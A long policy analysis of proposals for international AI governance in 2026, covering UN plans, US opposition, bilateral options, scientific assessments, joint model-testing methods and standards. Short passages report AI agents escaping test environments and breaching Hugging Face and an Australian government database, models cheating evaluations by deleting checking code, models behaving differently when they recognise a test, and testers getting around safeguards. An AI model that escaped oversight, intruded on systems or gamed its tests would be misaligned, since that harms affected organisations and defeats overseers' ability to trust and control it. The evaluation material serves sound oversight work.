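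The companies' requests deserve some caution. A single global standard would spare a developer from meeting dozens of national ones, and asking the Security Council for rules commits a developer to little while the Council cannot agree on any. But Altman and Amodei asked for arrangements that would expose their own companies' accidents to foreign governments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more disclosure than either, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also warned against concentrating AI in a few companies or countries.

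### Oversight within a year

Guterres had made the comparison with older technologies a year earlier, when he told the Security Council that states had met the challenges of nuclear arms and aviation by agreeing to rules and building institutions, according to a United Nations transcript. In 2026 his request became more specific about rules but not about institutions. On 22 September he called for a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he said member states should develop the framework within a year and put credible, independent oversight in place.

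The summit gave this only partial support. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, especially in developing countries, and for shared computing power. But the written outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in developing countries. The demand for oversight within a year came from Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

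A year is enough to write a framework but probably too short to set up an inspectorate, since the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report allowed more than 36 months for monitoring and verification. The deadline falls two months after the start of the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use that review to attach oversight to the UN panel or the Dialogue, and Guterres's wording would permit either that or a new agency.

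Other supporters propose different designs. Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which works without a treaty. A body on that model would be new, but it would lack the treaty consent on which the strongest argument depends. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, wants the G20 to seek a single set of global standards when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). The Paris Declaration, a diplomatic text on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page from 10 November, includes a warning that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. That warning is compatible with a new body, but it is not a request for one.

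### A body without the main AI powers

The obvious objection to such an organization is that the countries it most needs would not join. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the 21-country statement when Stanciuc reported on it. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and the American delegate to the Security Council also rejected new global structures. An organization of the signatories alone would fail on coverage, and on access because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. It could also do harm if governments took its existence as a sign that somebody was checking.

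Supporters reply that not every missing state is hostile. Britain wants to broker its own agreement, France called the Council meeting, and China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to the summary of The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China has also founded its own organization, and the United States may find it hardest to accept a body that China would join because it belongs to the UN.

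Treaties can also begin without important states. France and China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, twenty-two years after it entered into force. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest arsenals, were members from the beginning. The precedent is weaker for AI because the missing state would be the one with the leading developers.

Market access gives the signatories more leverage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips, so countries that stayed out could lose both export sales and chip supplies. The European Union already applies binding rules to AI that foreign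 companies sell there, and the Netherlands, which signed the statement, controls exports of chip-making equipment.

But import rules apply to what a company sells, and some of the risk arises before a sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Members of a new organization could make inspections a condition of selling in their markets. A developer that wanted those customers might agree, but its government could forbid the inspections if it regarded the models as strategic assets. Without American consent, the organization could still collect incident reports from its members, train staff and work out how to protect secrets. Those preparations would be useful if the United States later consented, and they would shorten the delay that the UN AI Advisory Body feared if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

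## The case for national and bilateral arrangements

Some governments think most of this work should be done nationally, so they do not see the lack of American consent as a gap. Each country would regulate the developers on its own territory, share what it learns with governments it trusts, and negotiate directly with a rival when both face the same danger.

Most of the leading AI developers are American and most of the others are Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments can regulate nearly all of them with the powers they already have over domestic companies. They can demand records, delay a release or prosecute. An international inspector would have to negotiate for access to records and could not delay a release or prosecute. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Trump administration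 stalled the release of its Mythos model. No international body could have made these decisions, whether or not they were wise.

Governments are also reluctant to share security information widely, and tests of AI models produce a lot of it. A test showing that a model can break into a hospital's network usually includes a working method for breaking in, which is both the most useful and the most dangerous part of the report. A government might share that method with two or three allies whose handling of secrets it knows, but it would be much less willing to give it to an organization of 193 members, some of which employ hackers. A small group may therefore see more evidence than a universal body, even one with stronger legal rights to it.

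National rules are also more accountable to the public, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not an international secretariat. Sam Altman accepted part of this argument when he told the Security Council that decisions about AI should rest with "governments accountable to the people they serve" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He added that this would take cooperation at the international level.

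A universal body could also stall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes the Security Council as paralyzed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, with permanent members using the veto more often. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that AI evolves faster than diplomats can agree and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Founders of a new organization could leave out the veto, but they could not rule out capture, in which one bloc wins enough posts and votes to turn the organization to its own purposes. States could not then take back any secrets they had already given it.

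Direct deals between rivals have also produced some of the strictest verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Each side also stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and took disputes to a joint commission, with no international secretariat. A US–Chinese commission on AI could work in a similar way, and it would pass the coverage test from its first day. But its job would be harder, because copies of a model are not as easy to count as missiles. A two-party treaty also ends when one party leaves, as this one did in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

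The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. In September 2026, the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

### The American position

The United States has argued for national control more bluntly than any other government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports him saying that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure".

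Kratsios gave a democratic reason for national lawmaking. According to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report on the speech, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he said the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. He wanted countries to build the capacity to understand and use AI, in an open and cooperative system that rests on each nation's own infrastructure.

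The policy predates the incidents of summer 2026, which did not change it. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarizes the US alternative at the time as countries keeping control of their own AI policies and working with like-minded nations.

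President Trump told the General Assembly that "There is no global government" (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026), but he also disputes the danger of AI. Roytburg reports that he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard it needed was a "high IQ" president. His argument implies that few new rules are needed, whereas Kratsios's is about which government should make them.

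National governments can fill the gaps only if they want to, which is the weak point in using the United States as the main case. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). China, by contrast, has rules on algorithms and training data and requires clear labels on AI-generated content. Trump has also said that his administration already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and its treatment of Anthropic suggests that it does. But a government that uses such power case by case gives other countries no standard to rely on, and a later president may use it differently.

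The US administration cooperates on AI through partnerships among free-market economies. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply chains behind AI. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". He offered "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to building every layer of the technology at home. The related *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, investment and joint exports of AI technology, but contains no commitments on dangerous capabilities, incident reports or checks on developers. The partnerships may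 well make their members richer, but they do not improve verification or emergency coordination.

The United States does cooperate on testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, founded the evaluation network and hosted a meeting of its members in San Diego in December 2025. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center says it takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises to keep advocating for American interests, and says the network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflects much of the center's own work.

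The network is good evidence that a government opposed to global governance will still agree on methods with a small group. The stated aims show that capture is a risk in small groups too. A government outside the network could fairly suspect that the network's technical practices serve American policy, much as Washington suspects the UN of serving other states.

### Why others stayed off the 21-country statement

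The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join September's call for control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Security Council debate a day later, in which all five permanent members spoke, does not support reading the six absences as a preference for national control. The table combines ABC News's account with a Chinese-language report by Xinhua's correspondents, 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

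| Permanent member | What its delegate argued for | Who would make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No pause and no new global structure | Each government |
| Russia | Human control over AI; talks by consensus, between governments only | Each government |
| China | Development and security together; free choice of technology; open-source models | The UN, without details |
| France | Common rules, stronger safeguards and a global governance mechanism | The UN |
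| Britain | Safe AI, transparent companies and better defenses against accidents | Governments, with common standards through the G20 |

Only Russia came close to the American view. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin (as Xinhua gives the name), said that each state should decide its own controls. Russia's support complicates the argument from accountability, because a government can hold that position whether or not its voters can remove it.

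France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, compared AI with the early atomic age and wanted governments to write the rules together within the UN, so France could hardly have been avoiding international oversight.

Britain's plan for the G20 competes with the statement, because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to be the broker there and may prefer not to sign one side's text beforehand. Miliband told the Council that the companies' warnings were right and that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. According to the United Nations record, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, called "resilience" the only way forward in the Council's 2025 debate, so Britain now wants considerably more from other governments than it did a year earlier.

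The G20 is a reasonable place to try because it includes all six absent governments and can start work without a treaty. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there as easily as it could veto one at the Security Council. It also has no permanent secretariat, and its presidency changes every year, so Britain has until the end of 2027 to get an agreement that its successor will want to maintain.

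China is the hardest of the six to classify. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes its position as a call for shared global governance. At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for every country to be free to choose its AI technology. He warned governments against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forces others to take sides, and warned against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". He also urged countries to promote open-source models.

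These requests fit Chinese commercial interests, since Chinese developers lead in models that anyone can download. They also fit the proposed Shanghai organization, which any state may join. Fu's reported remarks offered little on the functions that nobody performs, and a call for solidarity does not settle who would inspect a Chinese developer. China's position is therefore compatible with a UN role in discussion and development, and with strict national control over everything else.

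Open models also weaken the argument from geography, because two governments that control today's developers will not necessarily control the use of models already released. A government can stop a company from releasing a model, but once people abroad have downloaded it, neither the government nor the company can recall it. The spread of such models has benefits too. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

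Japan's and India's positions are harder to interpret. Japan's interest in the American-led partnership suggests that it puts growth and supply chains first. India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, so its absence probably does not reflect a general dislike of international meetings on AI.

### Countries outside the deal

The main objection to national and bilateral arrangements is that they leave most of the world exposed to risks it has no say in. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, said in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the power to slow the race belongs to a few companies and the governments that host them. She wanted the UN to make sure everyone else was not "simply the track that the AI race is run on".

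On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database in June. Kratsios's advice to make laws for one's own people is of limited use here, because Australia can make such an intrusion a crime but has no authority over how an American company builds and tests its agents. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone, and Dario Amodei said much the same of nations in general.

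Supporters of national control have a partial answer, which is to assign problems to different levels of governance according to their type. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told Stokel-Walker that national governments, regional bodies and effective industry self-regulation should handle whatever they can. Schüür said the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting and sharing information about AI incidents. This approach keeps most regulation national, but it also means accepting that one of the two largest gaps needs an international answer.

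Another reply is that countries can benefit from a deal they did not sign. The 1987 missile treaty made Western Europe safer, although only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties. Europeans had some say in it because many of the missiles were based in their countries. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a separate agreement with the United States allowing Soviet inspectors onto the bases. In AI, the Netherlands has comparable leverage through its chip-making equipment, and countries that host large data centers might have it too. Liberia, whose ambassador warned the Council against hesitating, has no such leverage.

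The case for a bilateral agreement between the United States and China is convincing for dangers that threaten everyone, such as an AI system that escapes human control, because the two countries would protect others by protecting themselves. It fails where their interests differ from those of other countries. The two could agree to keep the most capable models from everyone else and call that a safety measure, and countries outside the agreement would have no way to tell whether it was.

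The most practical defense is that the alternative, a vote in an organization that the United States ignores, would give those countries a voice but little protection from American models. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, thinks any UN role beyond frank discussion depends on persuading the American government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task". Until then, smaller requests are more realistic. Countries outside a US–Chinese deal could ask the two governments to publish its terms, warn others of dangers they discover, and let more states join later.

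## Who assesses the science and tests the models

A warning about a dangerous model helps only a government that can judge it. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). That is a problem for all three camps, because each of their plans depends on governments agreeing at least roughly on what the models can do.

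Two groups of experts now summarize the science for governments, and the evaluation network works on methods for testing the models themselves.

### Two scientific assessments

The UN panel has forty members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years from a list the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, as do two Chinese experts, all in a personal capacity.

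The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Britain led twenty-eight countries and the European Union in launching it around the Bletchley summit of 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Yoshua Bengio chairs it and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. According to the UK government, thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN can each nominate someone to a group that advises Bengio on the content, but they do not approve the text.

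| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writing team |
| Published so far | A preliminary report in July 2026 and briefs on particular subjects from September | An interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
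| Pace | First report three months after the first meeting, then one a year | About one a year |
| Policy advice | May inform policy but not prescribe it | Does not recommend policies |

Both are very fast by the standards of international science. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke compares the UN panel with the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years, and with its biodiversity counterpart, which takes about three. Those bodies are slow partly because governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries line by line. Governments don't have to approve the AI panel's findings, which avoids the standoffs that now delay climate reports but also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore.

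The panel's speed also limits scrutiny. It wrote its preliminary report in one three-day meeting and more than sixty online ones. Its short briefs, the first of which concerned the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, go through less review than the annual report. The members claim broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point. Trading some scrutiny for speed is probably right for a subject that changes within months, provided that readers treat each report as provisional.

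Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a leading figure and the UN panel relies on the Safety Report for some of its most important statements. The Safety Report is the panel's reference for its statement that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Both points may well be correct, but their appearance in both reports is not independent confirmation.

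The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also less clearly independent than its name suggests. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of developing countries when governments designed the panel, recalls that they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the UN's technology office, ODET, to run the secretariat. ODET now coordinates the secretariat, and staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the first report. ODET and the panel insist in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

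But the preliminary report contains passages that favor the UN. The panel described a UN-based platform as a promising place for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and thought the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI might help poorer countries. Neither breaks the rule against prescribing policy, but both come close. Oweke worries more about industry, since four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies.

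None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, but outsiders have little to check the panel against. The resolution that created it left its working methods open, whereas the climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that sets rules on conflicts of interest and report approval. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on such rules and publish them. After the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had still not explained how it understood or secured its independence.

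Of the five tests, the panel passes the one on mandate. Its coverage is mixed, because American experts take part while their government opposes the panel. The Safety Report does somewhat better on coverage, since the United States and China were both invited to nominate advisers. But an invitation doesn't guarantee participation, and Australia's seat was still empty in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

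Neither assessment has enough access to the evidence. The General Assembly told the panel to synthesize existing research, so the panel can neither test a model nor demand a developer's unpublished results. Its mandate also excludes military AI, and the panel interprets this as excluding chemical and biological misuse wherever the military domain is involved. Its members could not yet say how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. A better-paid panel would have the same trouble if companies held the decisive evidence in their own files.

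The panel also has limited capacity. The secretariat said the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a philanthropic fund. The panel's effect on governments is hard to judge after a few months, but it has an audience, since Bengio addressed the Security Council two days after its first brief came out. Existing bodies do much more to build consensus than they did in 2023, but the grade is still "partly performed".

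### What the evaluation network does

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members' institutes run the tests and use the network to compare their methods. The network has no laboratory of its own.

They have done this most directly in joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it had just been given. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the score.

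In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into dropping its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tested only in English, or relied on the automated grader in every case, would have missed these differences.

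The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led that on cyberattacks. The testers used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on problems with testing methods than on how dangerous the models were.

Meta had published the weights of the Llama model, and the two models in the second exercise were also open to download, so each institute could run them without asking permission. This is a sensible way to calibrate testing methods, but it means that the most international tests have mostly examined models whose developers had already given up control over access.

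### The July 2026 guidance

*Best Practice* summarizes what members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have learned. The network completed it for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning anyone who tests a model without having built it, and covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores the answers.

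An evaluator should first write down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, such as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "intelligence". The evaluator then looks for an existing benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) that measures this, and checks that it is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart. If the benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, a high score shows only that the model has seen the questions before.

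The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. Skipping it can make a capable model look weak. Overdoing it can make a model look strong only on the questions that the evaluator used for practice. To prevent this, members recommend dividing the questions into three groups that do not overlap:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand;
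- about 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts and settings;
- the other 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at until the tuning is over.

Splitting a benchmark and keeping only some questions for the final score makes that score less precise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's post for the network, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range within which its true ability plausibly lies, runs from 74 to 89 percent. If a benchmark had 200 questions and the evaluator kept 50 for the final score, the range would be about 20 points wide, and two models would have to differ a lot before anyone could tell which was better. The network's members acknowledge that their percentages for the split are a rule of thumb, and that the absolute number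 of questions matters more.

During the test, the evaluator should start with small trial runs, repeat each question several times and keep full logs. People should check a sample of the automated grader's decisions. They should also read transcripts, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up answers online or deleting the part of a program that checks their work. Much of this is ordinary good practice in experimental science. It is valuable because ten governments have written down the same version, which should make a result from Seoul easier to compare with one from London.

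The exclusions matter more for AI risk. Members left out agentic evaluations, tests of whether safeguards withstand attack, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. They also left out studies of how much a model helps people cause harm, the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results. An institute that wants to know whether an agent might escape from a test environment, or whether a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen, therefore has to look elsewhere. The UN panel argued that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment, not just the model.

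Members chose to begin with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, and said later publications might cover the rest. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, names agentic capabilities as the next priority. Several institutes have also written about questions the network has not agreed on. Singapore's institute discusses how to test systems instead of models, and France's discusses how to choose between tests when money and time are short.

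The hardest open problem may be that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators should report when a model's output mentions being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this, so even a perfectly conducted test could be falsely reassuring.

### Testing by invitation

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. One exception is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. In most of the network's member countries, though, institutes see unreleased models because the companies agree to show them.

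Such access can still produce valuable findings. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its biological and cyber abilities, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards, and got around most of the safeguards they tried. An outsider could have discovered this after the launch, but the institutes could tell Anthropic beforehand. The institutes had no power to stop the release, and this kind of test does not verify compliance, since there was no international rule for Anthropic to follow.

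Some checks require deeper access to a model than the ability to ask it questions. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being honest. The UN panel noted that outsiders can assess such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives a trusted evaluator deeper access. The panel called the institutions that independently assess capability and risk "embryonic".

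Members are also free to decide how much they tell one another. The Canadian institute proposes three levels of disclosure: enough for the public to understand a result, more sensitive details for trusted bodies such as the network's members, and full findings for the developer, who has to repair the flaws. It thinks evaluators could send network members the methods that defeated a model's safeguards, but they would not be required to. Countries outside the network, including every African country except Kenya, would be left out.

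Testing is "partly performed". The network's members have agreed to work on methods, but it fails on coverage because China is not a member, and on access because it has no right to see any model. The capacity to test exists, but only in a few national institutes. As for effect, the guidance is only a few months old, and no published decision by a developer or a regulator is clearly based on it yet.

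### What changed with the name

The network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, and officials presented the change as a matter of focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described members as strengthening their commitment to the science of measurement. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the membership stayed the same.

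There is a good case that only the network's name changed. Its joint exercises had been about method from the beginning, and it had never ruled on the safety of any model, so it did not lose that role. The old name, which referred to safety institutes, had also become inaccurate, because two of the biggest members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

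But the network's founding mission in 2024 was broader, covering research on risks, common approaches to testing, shared guidance, and help for countries at every level of development to take part. Since the change, members have described their purpose mainly as supporting trust and adoption. The British minister responsible for AI called trust "the foundation of progress". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all. A risk model explains how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without one, it is unclear what a score on a cyber test implies about harm. Some participants reasonably objected that not every test is meant to measure risk.

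The renaming therefore narrowed the joint work somewhat. It did not stop any national institute from testing for dangerous capabilities, and a shared method can serve a safety regulator as well as a bank choosing a chatbot. But governments now do less to decide together whether a test result is alarming. The new name also has a practical advantage, because it fits the reasons Washington gives for taking part.

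### Pooled safety research

Researchers test models to find problems and do other safety research to fix them. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found no international effort to do either. Some efforts exist now, but most are modest. At the network's founding meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, although each funder was to spend its own share. The British and American institutes have written together on how to analyze test logs.

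The Alignment Project, which Britain's institute started in July 2025, is closer to real pooling. It began with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended. Its partners include Canada's institute, charitable funders and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. It gives outside researchers grants and computing power for experiments they could not otherwise afford. Still, it is a British program with foreign partners, and no group of states governs it.

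Pooling money in this way avoids one danger Ho and colleagues saw in a large joint laboratory, that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models need the most work. It does not solve the other problem, access to models. Grant holders can study open models freely, but they can study the most capable closed models only on terms the developers set.

The function as Ho and colleagues defined it, which includes testing, is "partly performed", mostly because of testing. No international body has both a clear mandate and a budget for making models safer. China is outside the network and the Alignment Project, although its developers release many of the open models that researchers in both use or could use. Safety research may be the easiest of these tasks to share with China, since a method for controlling an AI system gives a rival little to exploit, unlike a list of the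 system's weaknesses.

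## Who sets standards and helps apply them

International bodies have written many more rules for AI than they have tested models. Some rules are principles that set out aims such as fairness or safety, and others are technical standards that describe how an organization can meet those aims. A treaty can oblige governments to act, but by mid-2026 too few had ratified the first AI treaty for it to take effect. More bodies set standards than perform any other function in AI governance, but very little of their work deals with the most capable models.

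### Principles and a treaty

The OECD's five principles of 2019 are that developers and users of AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be open about how their systems work, keep them robust and safe, and be accountable for them. China, which is not an OECD member, endorsed the principles only indirectly, through the G20.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is longer and in places stricter. It says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China and 192 other members approved it, but the United States had left UNESCO in 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

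Both texts were easy to agree on partly because they leave the difficult choices open. For example, they give a developer that wants its model to be "safe" little help in deciding which failures to tolerate.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would turn some of the same aims into law. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments began signing in September 2024, and Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council of Europe counts every G7 member as a signatory, although the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no separate signatures from France, Germany or Italy, which take part through the European Union.

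By the end of June 2026, the European Union was the only signatory that had ratified the treaty. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. China took no part in the negotiations and cannot join until the treaty is in force.

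Even then, the treaty would constrain AI companies only to a limited extent. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and each can choose how to deal with private developers. The EU filed a declaration on that choice when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty may well improve how governments use AI, but it has no rule about which models a company may release.

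### From proposal to published standard

Technical standards are more specific. ISO and IEC write their AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Each country has one vote. The committee's chair and manager are American, and in November 2024 its working groups had leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). More than 35 national bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, attended the April 2026 meeting described in IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

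A standard goes through six stages, which ISO describes on its website. Participating members are countries that have committed to working and voting on a committee's drafts.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote for three months on whether to start | A simple majority, with at least five members nominating experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes drafts | Agreement among the experts, who act as individuals and not as delegates |
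| Committee | Participating members comment and vote, sometimes on several drafts | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote for three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no for two months | The same majorities |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat publishes the text | None |

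In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members. If all of them voted on a draft, at least 26 would have to approve it. If 50 countries voted in total, 13 votes against would block it. So neither the United States nor China could block a standard alone, though the United States could block a text at the G20 on its own.

Standards take a long time to write. *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives a limit of 36 months for a new standard and nine months for the shortest route, which skips most of the drafting stages. ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known AI standard, took 38 months from project approval in October 2020 to publication in December 2023, and an advisory group had begun considering it a year before the approval. ChatGPT was released two years into the drafting. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, although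 a committee can start a revision earlier.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage its work with AI. IEC (2023) describes it as the first such standard. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and put people in charge of it. Staff must identify the risks of the AI systems the organization makes or uses, and assess how those systems could affect individuals and society. The organization then compares its safeguards with a list in the standard and records its reasons for leaving any out. It audits itself, corrects any problems and repeats the cycle.

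Independent companies, most of them private, check whether an organization has done this and issue the certificates, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. ISO does not do this checking itself. The organization that wants a certificate pays the auditor, such as the German firm DQS, and in many countries a national accreditation body checks that the auditors are competent. ISO and IEC have also published a standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006.

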